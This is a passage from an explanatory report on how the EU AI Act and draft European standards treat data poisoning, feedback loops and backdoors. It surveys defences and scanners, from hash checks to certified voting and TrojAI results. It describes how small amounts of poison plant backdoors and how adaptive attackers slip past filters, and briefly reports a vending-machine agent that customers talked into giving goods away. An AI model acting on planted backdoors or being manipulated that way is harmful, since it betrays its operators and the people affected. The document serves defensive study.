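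The ranking company would have to make these choices itself. It might decide that the share of suitable people near the top of the list should stay stable, both overall and for each group of applicants. The disturbances could include doctored CVs and recruiters who increasingly follow the ranking. Another company with a worse product could report a better result by choosing an easier measure and easier disturbances. Tamponi and colleagues warn that vague rules invite such arbitrary choices, and they want standards for particular uses to narrow them.

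The wording fits agents less well than it fits ranking systems. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, and many agent tasks have none. For example, an agent that allocates scarce housing support has to balance need, efficiency and local policy, so reasonable people could disagree with any of its decisions. Consistency measures have the same weakness because they usually track how accuracy varies over time.

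Robustness suits agents better, but Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act treats it too narrowly. The Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans, and feedback loops for systems that change after release, but not an agent that starts to pursue its goal by unacceptable means. They describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had an agent run a vending machine. In Anthropic's own offices, an improved version did much better than the first, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The new customers were good at talking the agent into things. No component had failed, so a backup would have made no difference.

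Article 9 partly makes up for this by requiring providers to look for risks throughout the system's life instead of relying on a few measures. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The organisation using an agent often decides which tools the agent can access and what it may do without approval, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act requires too little of those organisations.

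There is still a good case for flexible wording. Nolte and colleagues note that nobody can foresee every attack and that attackers adapt to each new defence. Precise rules can also become wrong. If the Act had required systems to withstand poisoning of 0.1% of their training data, it would have matched the usual assumption of its time. But Souly and colleagues' backdoors needed only 250 documents, far less poison than that, which would have made the rule look badly designed. A provider could have passed by testing against a crude attack at 0.1% and still been open to a much smaller, better-aimed one. A duty tied to the state of the art would have required providers to take the new result into account.

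Flexible wording works only if someone competent checks how providers use it. Most Annex III providers assess themselves, so they choose the measure, the threshold and the acceptable risk, and then decide whether they have passed. The ranking company could protect itself by recording and justifying these choices before it sees the results. An authority would have much more reason to trust a threshold set then than one set afterwards.

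## What do technical standards and other regulators add?

A technical standard could spare the ranking company much of the argument over what level of robustness or cybersecurity is "appropriate". Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are the ones with legal weight. By October 2026 only one of those requested for the AI Act was ready, and it covers quality management, not the technical requirements in Article 15.

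### What changes when a standard is in force

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but if a provider does so, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. The presumption starts only after the Commission has reviewed the finished standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

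Suppose an authority doubts that the ranking company did enough to keep doctored CVs out of its training data. If the company followed a cited cybersecurity standard, it can point to the relevant clauses, and the authority must then show that the system still falls short. Without such a standard, the company must itself explain which attacks it considered, why its measures suit them, what its tests found and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

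The company must also argue that its measures match the state of the art. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which orders the standards, describes the state of the art as what "is accepted as good practice in technology", and adds that this doesn't necessarily include research still at an experimental stage. The description is addressed to the people writing the standards. The company could still reasonably cite it to explain why it didn't use a backdoor detector that only its inventors had tested, but not to excuse failing to record who edited the hiring data.

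The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so following a cybersecurity standard creates no presumption about feedback loops. Each standard must have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and lists any relevant requirements it leaves out. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's research centre, adds that documents containing only guidance and recommendations can't create a presumption.

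One drawback is that a standard changes only when a committee revises it, while the state of the art keeps moving. A company that followed a 2027 standard might still benefit from the presumption in 2029, after attackers had found a way around its measures, unless an authority could prove that the system was no longer adequate.

### Which standards are ready?

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together, for standards in ten areas. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. The quality-management standard, EN 18286, was the first to get its citation, which the Commission announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

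EN 18286 should help the ranking company show that it has proper procedures, such as one for approving retrained versions, but having them doesn't show that a retrained version hasn't been poisoned.

The table lists the standards that matter most for the three risks. It draws on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, and on later project pages. "prEN" marks a draft or planned European standard.

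| Standard | Subject | Latest known status | Which of the three risks it should cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 | None directly, though its procedures apply to all three |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft published in May 2026, comment period over | Data poisoning and model poisoning |
| prEN 18284 | Data sets | In development | Poisoned data, and bias in training data |
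| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development | Bias, including bias from feedback loops |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Scope published | None directly, though it affects how providers measure all three |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began in August 2026 | Feedback loops |

The quality-management standard's timeline gives a rough idea of how long the others may take. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced that its enquiry, the stage at which national members comment and vote, would open within weeks. The citation came about a year later. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard could be in force by mid-2027, some months before the duties for hiring systems begin. To be ready by the time those duties begin, the robustness standard would need to reach its enquiry by about the end of 2026. That looks unlikely, since the project only began in August. These estimates rest on a single example,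 which is weak evidence, and the committees may get faster.

The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

Under the draft standard prEN 18282, a provider first describes the system's circumstances, then identifies its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks. The provider then chooses measures, tests them and documents the result. CEN-CENELEC has published the draft's contents list, its scope and many of its definitions, but not the detailed requirements.

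The draft has separate clauses for data poisoning and model poisoning, each with five parts that follow the Act's verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. It defines a control as a measure meant to "limit, contain, or manage the consequences" of an attack over time. This supports reading the Act's "control for" as limiting the damage from an attack that succeeds.

Under the definitions, detection can take place during training, deployment or operation. A provider could therefore look for poisoned data before training and odd behaviour afterwards. The contents list does not divide the clause on threats to generative AI into the same five parts, although many of the newer attacks target generative systems.

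Nolte and colleagues left open whether providers must take organisational measures against attacks as well as technical ones. The draft's scope covers both, but its annex on organisational controls is only "informative", which in a standard means recommended, not required. A rule about which employees may edit the hiring records could be either a requirement or only a recommendation.

Three of the testing clauses matter particularly for poisoning:

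- *Life cycle triggers* appears among the testing requirements, so it presumably deals with when a provider must test. For the ranking company, the important question is whether each quarterly retraining counts. Until the final text is available, it would be sensible to assume that it does.
- *Poisoning resistance testing* has its own clause, separate from the one on adversarial testing. This is a sound division, because a model can resist altered inputs well and still contain a backdoor.
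- *Acceptance criteria* should help a provider decide whether it has passed. The request calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" wherever they are applicable, which would reduce the freedom that self-assessing providers have to pick an easy threshold.

Judging by CEN-CENELEC's page numbers, the clauses on poisoning tests and acceptance criteria each run to about a page at most. That leaves little room for separate tests or thresholds for a hiring tool, a medical scanner and a chatbot, so providers will probably still have to work out much of the detail themselves. The JRC brief anticipated this, and suggested that standards set security objectives and specify how to verify them through testing, mainly for the system as a whole, because defences for a single model or data set can't be perfectly effective.

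If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the draft also lets the provider take an alternative measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft allows this because techniques are not equally mature or available for every kind of system. The ranking company, for instance, can't inspect the data behind the language model it downloaded, so it might instead test the model more heavily and limit how much the model's output can affect a ranking. A company that skipped an available technique because it was expensive would have a weaker argument, although the public definitions don't specify where the limit is.

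National members have commented on the draft. The Serbian standards body, ISS (2026), records that a 12-week ballot opened on 7 May 2026, so it would have ended on 30 July. In Lithuania, the public comment period closed on 14 July. No result appears to be public yet.

The enquiry result matters more than usual because a draft that gets a positive result can skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this temporary arrangement, which leaves comments for the next version. If it applies to prEN 18282, a problem that commenters spotted in 2026, such as the overlap between its definitions of data poisoning and prompt injection, could remain in the first version that providers rely on. The Commission's review before citation would be the last chance to catch it.

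Outsiders will find it hard to check any of this. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice had already recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards in 2024. Access matters in practice to small providers, which need to read the requirements to prepare for them.

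### Who is writing the rules on feedback loops?

The Commission's request requires the robustness standard to cover everything in Article 15(4), including feedback loops, but this standard is the furthest behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, shows that the plan in May 2025 was to treat accuracy and robustness together. The committee has since split them. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the separate robustness project and lists no draft.

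The data standards could fill some of the gap because they must cover all of Article 10. That article applies to the ranking company's quarterly data sets whether or not its product counts as a system that keeps learning. The article's duty to examine data for bias specifically mentions outputs that influence later inputs (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*).

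Davenport leads the working group responsible for the data-set and bias standards, and his slides outline both drafts as of June 2025. The data-set draft had headings for poisoned data and poisoned annotations, both of which referred readers to the cybersecurity standard. Annotations are labels that people or machines add to data. The bias draft had headings for reducing bias in raw data and in annotations. No heading in either draft mentioned feedback loops. They might still come under annotations, since a recruiter's choice is a label and the ranking can influence it. The drafts may also have changed a good deal since June 2025.

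Three different working groups are writing the standards for cybersecurity, robustness and data. The standards could omit feedback loops if each group assumes that another is covering them. The JRC brief urged the committees to coordinate these subjects closely.

The accuracy standard may help more than its title suggests, because the request defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. It distinguishes this from statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure. A standard that applied this definition would require the ranking company to show that its system finds people who can do the job, not only that it predicts recruiters' choices.

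Even a finished robustness standard is unlikely to give exact instructions. According to the JRC brief, the standard would set criteria for choosing measures and conditions for testing them, but would not list every technique. For example, it probably won't specify the share of vacancies for which the ranking company should hide the ranking.

### Standards and guidance outside the AI Act

Several other texts cover some of the same ground, but none of them gives a provider a presumption under the AI Act.

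ETSI EN 304 223 is the standard most easily mistaken for a harmonised one, because it is a European standard on AI security. The Official Journal had not cited it for the AI Act by October 2026. It may still be a good standard, and Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* quotes the chair of the responsible committee, Scott Cadzow, calling it "a common, rigorous foundation for securing AI systems". ETSI is a third European standards body, alongside CEN and CENELEC, and is best known for telecommunications. The Commission has told CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, so parts of the standard may reach providers indirectly.

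ISO/IEC 27090 is an international guidance document on security threats to AI systems. The draft European cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, still cited it as a draft in May 2026, but adapted its definition of data poisoning from it. As guidance, ISO/IEC 27090 couldn't create a presumption of conformity on its own.

In May 2025, US security agencies and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on securing the data behind AI systems. It covers tampering in the data supply chain, deliberately poisoned data and data drift. Drift is a gradual change in the data a system receives, and it may or may not come from a feedback loop.

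The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach, focusing on changes to a device's AI rather than attacks on it. A company that significantly changes the AI in an authorised medical device normally needs the FDA's permission again. Since 2022, US law has allowed the company to submit a *predetermined change control plan* in advance. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, assess their risks, and explain how the company will gather data, retrain and test. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but only in the way the plan describes.

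| Text | Does it bind anyone? | Poisoning | Feedback loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | No, but it would create a presumption once cited | A main subject | Outside its scope |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Not by itself, though a contract could require it | A main subject | Not a main subject |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | No | A main subject | Not a main subject |
| Joint advice on data security (2025) | No | A main subject | Only through data drift |
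| FDA change plans | The law and an authorised plan do, the guidance doesn't | Not a main subject | Not by name, but the plans govern retraining |

The security texts agree most clearly on basic record-keeping. Both the ETSI standard and the joint advice tell developers to document where training data came from, and both recommend cryptographic hashes so that others can check whether a file has changed. The ranking company could do both without waiting for the CEN and CENELEC standards, and the records would also serve as evidence under Articles 10 and 11.

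The plans the FDA approves closely resemble the planned changes that Article 43(4) of the AI Act allows for systems that keep learning. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a plan before a company can rely on it, whereas the ranking company would assess its own. An employer or an authority should therefore give more weight to the FDA's approval than to the ranking company's own list of planned changes.

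Neither system guarantees that the tests in a plan are the right ones. A hospital-software company might promise not to release any retrained version whose specificity falls below a stated minimum. That rule could have stopped the intensive-care model that Vaid and colleagues simulated, which raised many more false alarms after one round of retraining. But the test data would be misleading if doctors had already saved some of the patients because of the model's alerts. A correct warning about those patients would look like a false alarm, so the company could reject a sound model or approve one that had learned to ignore such patients.

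## Which defences keep poison out of training?

The applicant-ranking company has a lot of control over its hiring records, less over the applications people send in, and none over the text used to train the language model it downloaded. The cheapest defences come before training, when the company decides which data to accept and how to store it.

### Records, hashes and signatures

A provenance record lists where each item came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. It lets the company trace a doctored CV after an agency has submitted it, but it won't stop the agency from submitting it.

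Hashes protect data only after the company has accepted it. If a file has the same hash in June as in March, it has almost certainly not changed in between. But if someone had poisoned the hiring records in February, the March and June hashes would still match.

A digital signature also shows who approved the file. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. That check would expose a tampered model uploaded under a misspelt name if the downloader knew which key to expect.

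Carlini and colleagues proposed hash checks as a defence against attackers who buy lapsed web addresses. At first, only two of the image collections they studied came with hashes, and most popular download scripts for those two never checked them. Hash checks can also discard a lot of good data. One collection had 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Many of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker could craft a poisoned image to match it. The ranking company can avoid the problem by storing its own fixed copy of the data instead of links.

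### Delays and limits on who can add data

A waiting period gives people time to spot tampering. Carlini and colleagues suggested holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a while, then applying only later corrections from trusted editors. They estimated that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. The ranking company could likewise close each quarter's data set, wait two weeks, and let only a few named employees correct it.

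The company could also limit how many applications each source contributes to training. If an agency can supply at most 20 of a quarter's 10,000 applications, it can't reach the 50 or so poisoned examples that worked in several fine-tuning experiments. A dishonest agency could still register under three names, so the company would have to check who its sources are.

### Filtering out suspicious examples

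Filters flag examples that seem out of place. In the small threshold classifier from earlier, the attacker moved the threshold from 5 to 6.5 by adding two points at 20, both labelled low. If the provider rejects any low-labelled point above 7, the attacker can still get the same effect with points at exactly 7, but needs 15 of them, which makes the attack easier to notice.

Removing duplicates works against an attacker who pastes in the same text hundreds of times, but much less well against one who uses a language model to reword each copy. Filtering by loss removes examples that the model predicts badly, such as a strong CV falsely labelled as rejected. It often misses clean-label poison, and it may remove honest but unusual examples, such as the CV of a welder who became a head teacher.

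In 2018, researchers began to look for poison in a model's representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an input on the way to its answer. Examples that share a trigger often have something in common there that clean examples lack. The *spectral signatures* method takes all the examples with one label and finds the direction $v$ in which their representations $r_i$ vary most. It then scores each example by how far it lies from the average $\bar r$ in that direction:

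$$s_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The provider removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still cites this method as an example of a common approach. *Activation clustering*, also from 2018, divides each class's representations into two groups and flags a group as suspicious if it is unusually small.

Both methods rely on the poison standing out. An attacker who knows about them could craft examples whose representations lie among the clean ones, or use so few that $v$ reflects some ordinary difference, such as the one between long and short CVs. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) describes a "cat and mouse" game in which adaptive attacks quickly break defences that clean the data.

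The filters that developers use on language-model data are mostly designed to remove low-quality text, not poison. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same pages with their original comments, so the poison made little difference. Removing duplicate documents had no effect. But text in adverts never got into the data, because it wasn't in the plain text extracted from the pages.

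Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted false or biased claims. This makes sense, because a good rewrite preserves the text's meaning.

How well a filter works depends heavily on how hard the attacker tried to evade it. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier marked every poisoned text as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poison took the form of changelogs, forum answers and other ordinary documents on thousands of technical topics. Those documents all contained the attacker's command, so a developer might have found them by searching for commands that recur across unrelated pages. Such a search could miss a planted opinion, which need not contain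 any fixed string.

### Why a tiny miss rate matters

In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were too few. If an attacker planted 250, a filter that caught 60% of them would leave 100 and probably stop the attack. But the attacker can plant more. If a filter misses a share $q$ of the poison, the attacker needs to plant about $m/q$ documents to get $m$ through. With a miss rate of 1%, getting 250 through takes about 25,000.

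The largest model in that experiment learned from the equivalent of about 155 million documents, so 25,000 is 0.016% of the total. If attacks needed 0.1% of the data instead, an attacker facing the same filter would have to plant 15.5 million documents, a tenth of the total. Filters therefore offer much less protection when the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as the training data grows.

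Checking the flagged documents by hand would be impractical. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents, reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million of them.

Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run publicly released filters on their own text before they post it. An attacker who finds a style that passes can keep using it, so the misses aren't random, and the miss rate for that style may be close to 100%.

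Filters are more useful on small data sets. If an attacker needs 50 doctored CVs in the training data and a filter catches 90% of doctored CVs, the attacker has to submit 500. That would be 5% of the ranking company's quarterly data, which is hard to hide, and even harder if the company also limits how much data it takes from each source.

### A majority vote with a guarantee

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, assume that some poison will get in, and they limit its effect on the model's predictions. Their method is a certified defence, which means it comes with a proof that tampering with up to a stated number of training examples can't change a prediction.

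Suppose the ranking company uses a hash to split its training data into 51 parts, so that each example's part depends only on its own content. It trains a separate model on each part. For a new applicant, it runs all 51 models and takes the majority answer. Say 38 models vote to interview and 13 against.

Adding or removing one training example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. At worst, that vote switches from the winning side to the losing side, which cuts the lead by two. With $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, and leaving aside ties, the number of changes the result can withstand is

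$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor=\left\lfloor\frac{38-13}{2}\right\rfloor=12$$

After 12 switches the vote is 26 to 25, and the applicant still gets the interview. A thirteenth could overturn it.

Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one that may belong to a different part. The same vote therefore withstands 12 added examples but only 6 altered ones.

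The guarantee applies even if the company has already trained on poisoned data without knowing it. If the vote is 38 to 13 and an attacker added at most 12 examples, clean data would have led to the same answer, even when the applicant's CV contains a trigger. The guarantee rules out only that the poison decided the answer, which may still be wrong for other reasons.

### What the vote costs

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. The median guarantee is the number of changes to the training data after which the system would still classify at least half of the test images correctly.

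| Training data | Parts | Accuracy | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, if attackers can change only labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

Using more parts raises the maximum guarantee, which is half the number of parts, but weakens each model. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both accuracy and the median guarantee.

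The last row is much better because the attacker can change only labels. If the images are trustworthy, every model can learn general features from all of them and needs labels only from its own part. A changed label also affects one part instead of possibly two, because the method assigns images to parts without looking at their labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) builds on the same approach. This approach would suit the ranking company if the main worry were an employee who edits hiring decisions, but not if agencies were doctoring the CVs.

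Training the 50 CIFAR-10 models took 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, or about a minute and a half each.

The method loses more accuracy on harder tasks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested it on 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. Accuracy fell from 52.5% for a single model to 35.9% when the training data was split into three parts and 18.3% with 16. The researchers used smaller models for smaller parts, so total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9, but classifying the test images took about six to eight times as long. When the right category only had to be among the top 100 guesses, accuracy fell less, from 97.0% to 83.2% with 16 parts.

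Wang and Feizi suggest limiting the number of parts to roughly the size of the data set divided by the number of examples that one decent model needs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can do much better. If learning a task takes $n$ clean examples, a set of $N$ can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If the ranking company needs 500 applications to train a decent model, its set of 10,000 could tolerate perhaps a few dozen poisoned ones at most.

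### Is a guarantee against 12 examples enough?

The guarantee in the 38 to 13 vote covers up to twelve poisoned examples, so it wouldn't cover the attack that planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo with 50 to 90 examples, or the one that used 250 documents.

But those counts come from attacks on a single model, and the guarantee assumes that one bad example is enough to corrupt a model completely. Poisoning a smaller data set takes almost as many examples, so an attacker would probably need nearly as much poison for each part as for the whole set. Overturning the 38 to 13 vote takes 13 corrupted models, which means 650 examples at 50 per model, and more if the attacker can't choose which part an example goes into. This is a rough estimate, but it is consistent with experiments by Wang and Feizi, in which voting resisted simple backdoor attacks much larger than the guarantee covered.

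Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, found a similar gap with language models. Their attack altered 10% of the preference data and succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model. Against a vote among 20 models, it succeeded at most 6% of the time.

### Better guarantees, and guarantees for language models

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) strengthened the guarantee by letting the parts overlap. Rezaei and colleagues then added a run-off between the two leading answers. If 20 models vote for "cat", 16 for "dog" and 15 for "fox", the 15 "fox" models choose between "cat" and "dog" in the run-off. If 12 of them prefer "cat", its lead grows from 4 votes to 13.

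On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the overlapping method correctly classified 26.6% of test images with a guarantee against 18 changes. Rezaei and colleagues' best version reached 51.8%. Both took 32 times as much training as the original method. Most of the improvement came from averaging 32 models for each part, and the run-off added at most 3.7 percentage points. A run-off does not help with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to interview someone, because the second vote would repeat the first.

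Ghitu and Wicker extended voting to language models that write text or operate software tools. They split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small adapter for the same billion-parameter model on each part. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the system call a wrong tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3, but running them in parallel on enough hardware would remove the delay.

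A guarantee of 249 is close to the 250 documents in the pre-training experiment, but it covers only the fine-tuning data. Nobody is likely to pre-train 500 large language models to get the same protection for web text.

Voting also works when some of the data is known to be clean. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting to linked data, such as networks, and separates the clean items from those an attacker may have poisoned. The ranking company could likewise give all 51 models a carefully checked archive and split only the new applications among them, which should make each model more accurate.

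### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can influence a model. Researchers developed it to protect personal data, but the same limit applies to a poisoned example. At each training step, the developer calculates how every example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total.

A parameter $\varepsilon$ describes the strength of the protection, and smaller values are stronger. In the simplest version, if an attacker adds or removes $k$ examples, the probability of any particular outcome of training rises by at most a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$:

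$$\Pr[\text{bad model}\mid\text{poisoned data}]\le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{bad model}\mid\text{clean data}]$$

Suppose training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing a model with a certain fault. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, ten poisoned examples could raise this chance to at most 0.27%, and 50 could raise it to at most 15%. With $\varepsilon=1$, which would still count as fairly strong privacy for a neural network, seven examples push the limit above 100%, making it meaningless. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes the method as giving statistical guarantees in "limited poisoning scenarios". In practice, a model may resist more poison than these limits imply.

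The noise usually makes the model less accurate, and handling every example separately slows training. Accuracy tends to fall most for rare groups. A pattern that appears in only 20 CVs may be poison, or it may be the only information the company has about welders, and differential privacy suppresses it in either case.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) offers guarantees for ordinary training, without noise or separate parts. Such exact calculations usually become very slow as networks grow, so they are unlikely to help with large language models soon.

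### Which defences have the best evidence?

The table ranks the defences by the strength of the evidence that each one does what it is supposed to do, not by how useful it is.

| Rank | Defence | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hashes and signatures | Well-tested cryptography | Can't detect poison that was there before |
| 2 | Voting among separately trained models | Proof, and experiments | Small guarantees on hard tasks, and lower accuracy |
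| 3 | Differential privacy | Proof | The guarantee runs out after a few examples |
| 4 | Delays and limits on sources | Estimates from past Wikipedia edits, and simple arithmetic | Dishonest insiders and false identities |
| 5 | Filters | Experiments, mostly with known attacks | Attackers who adapt to them |

The ranking company should start with measures that cost little. It should keep a fixed, hashed copy of each quarter's data, record every change to the hiring decisions, and require a second person to approve edits. Limits on each source and a two-week wait rank lower but are also worth having, because they make it harder to get 50 doctored CVs into one quarter's data. Simple filters for near-duplicate CVs and suddenly common phrases will catch careless attackers. Differential privacy is a poor fit because the company already has too little data on unusual applicants.

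Voting is worth trying. With 51 parts, each model would learn from about 196 applications, roughly twice as many as in Ghitu and Wicker's experiment. At their 0.3 seconds per model, ranking one applicant would take about 15 seconds on a single processor, which is acceptable for a list that recruiters read the next day. If voting is not accurate enough, the company could keep its ordinary model and investigate applicants whom the vote and the model treat very differently, but the guarantee would then cover only the vote.

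The company could also put all of an agency's applications into the same part. One dishonest agency could then change only one vote, however many CVs it sent, and a 38 to 13 result would withstand 12 dishonest agencies instead of 12 doctored CVs. Wang and Feizi mention a similar method that divides data by date. But a model trained mainly on one agency's welders will judge office staff badly, so the company would have to test whether the vote is still accurate.

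However, all 51 models would start from the same downloaded language model. If that model already contained a backdoor, all 51 could vote for the output the attacker wants.

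## Can a hidden backdoor be found or removed in a finished model?

The ranking company has only the finished weights of the language model it downloaded. To check for a backdoor, it could try to reconstruct a trigger, look for odd patterns in the weights, examine the model's internal activity, or watch for suspicious behaviour in use. Each approach has caught backdoors that researchers planted as a test, but none can show that a model has no backdoor.

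### Reconstructing the trigger

The best-known early method came from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). If a small sticker makes an image classifier label anything as a stop sign, then a small change is enough to move any image to that label. Labels without a backdoor need a much larger change. The team writes a stamped image as

$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\Delta$ is a pattern of colours, and the mask $m$ sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel. For each label, the method searches for the smallest mask that moves images of every other kind to that label. Suppose a classifier has 43 labels, and 42 of them need masks of around 100 pixels while one needs only 10. That label is probably the attacker's target, and its mask is a rough copy of the trigger.

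The defender needs the model, some correctly labelled images and computing power, but no poisoned examples. The basic method assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on almost any image, and that most labels have no backdoor. It would suit the ranking company badly because a model that only decides whether to interview someone has two labels, so the defender could compare a suspicious label with only one other.

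Text is also much harder to search. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{22}$ five-token triggers, and a word can't change gradually as a colour can. For text classifiers, researchers got around this by searching over weighted mixtures of the whole vocabulary, then gradually forcing the mixture towards a single word.

### What a large independent test found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme to test such methods. Teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives most results as an AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random backdoored model than to a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

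The table compares the best reported trigger reconstruction with a simple classifier that looked only at the weights.

| Models under test | Trigger reconstruction | Weight classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| More varied object detectors, 2023 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Game-playing agents in randomised settings, 2023 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

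The weight classifier is fast because it never runs the suspect model, but in each of these rounds it needed 121 to 288 example models to learn from, some clean and some backdoored. A provider that has downloaded one unusual model won't have such a collection. Weight analysis also became less effective as models grew. It works best when the defender has the clean model that the suspect one was fine-tuned from, because subtracting the clean model's weights leaves only the changes.

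Trigger reconstruction did better on large models but needed far more computation. In one object-detection round, existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours per model, when the limit was ten minutes. A scanner built for the task finished in a few hundred seconds.

False alarms were a persistent problem, and an AUC does not give their rate. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that behave much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans". A provider might reasonably want to fix a natural Trojan, but finding one doesn't show that anyone attacked the model.

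The detectors had trouble with weaker backdoors too. Four of them had perfect scores on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors had made little difference in an earlier round on question-answering models. An unreliable trigger can still be useful to an attacker. For example, a dishonest recruitment agency that sends hundreds of CVs might accept a phrase that works a third of the time.

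### Scanners for language models

BAIT, which came out of TrojAI, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model produce a fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence tends to make the rest unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a first word and checks whether a highly predictable sequence follows. Its developers reported an average AUC of 0.98 in tests on 125 language models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which included a stealthier attack that needs two triggers at once. Using BAIT doesn't require knowing the trigger or the output, but the method assumes that the output is fixed.

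Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe, exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
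2. It finds strings that recur across these outputs.
3. It scores each candidate string by its effect on the model.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The score in the third step is

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

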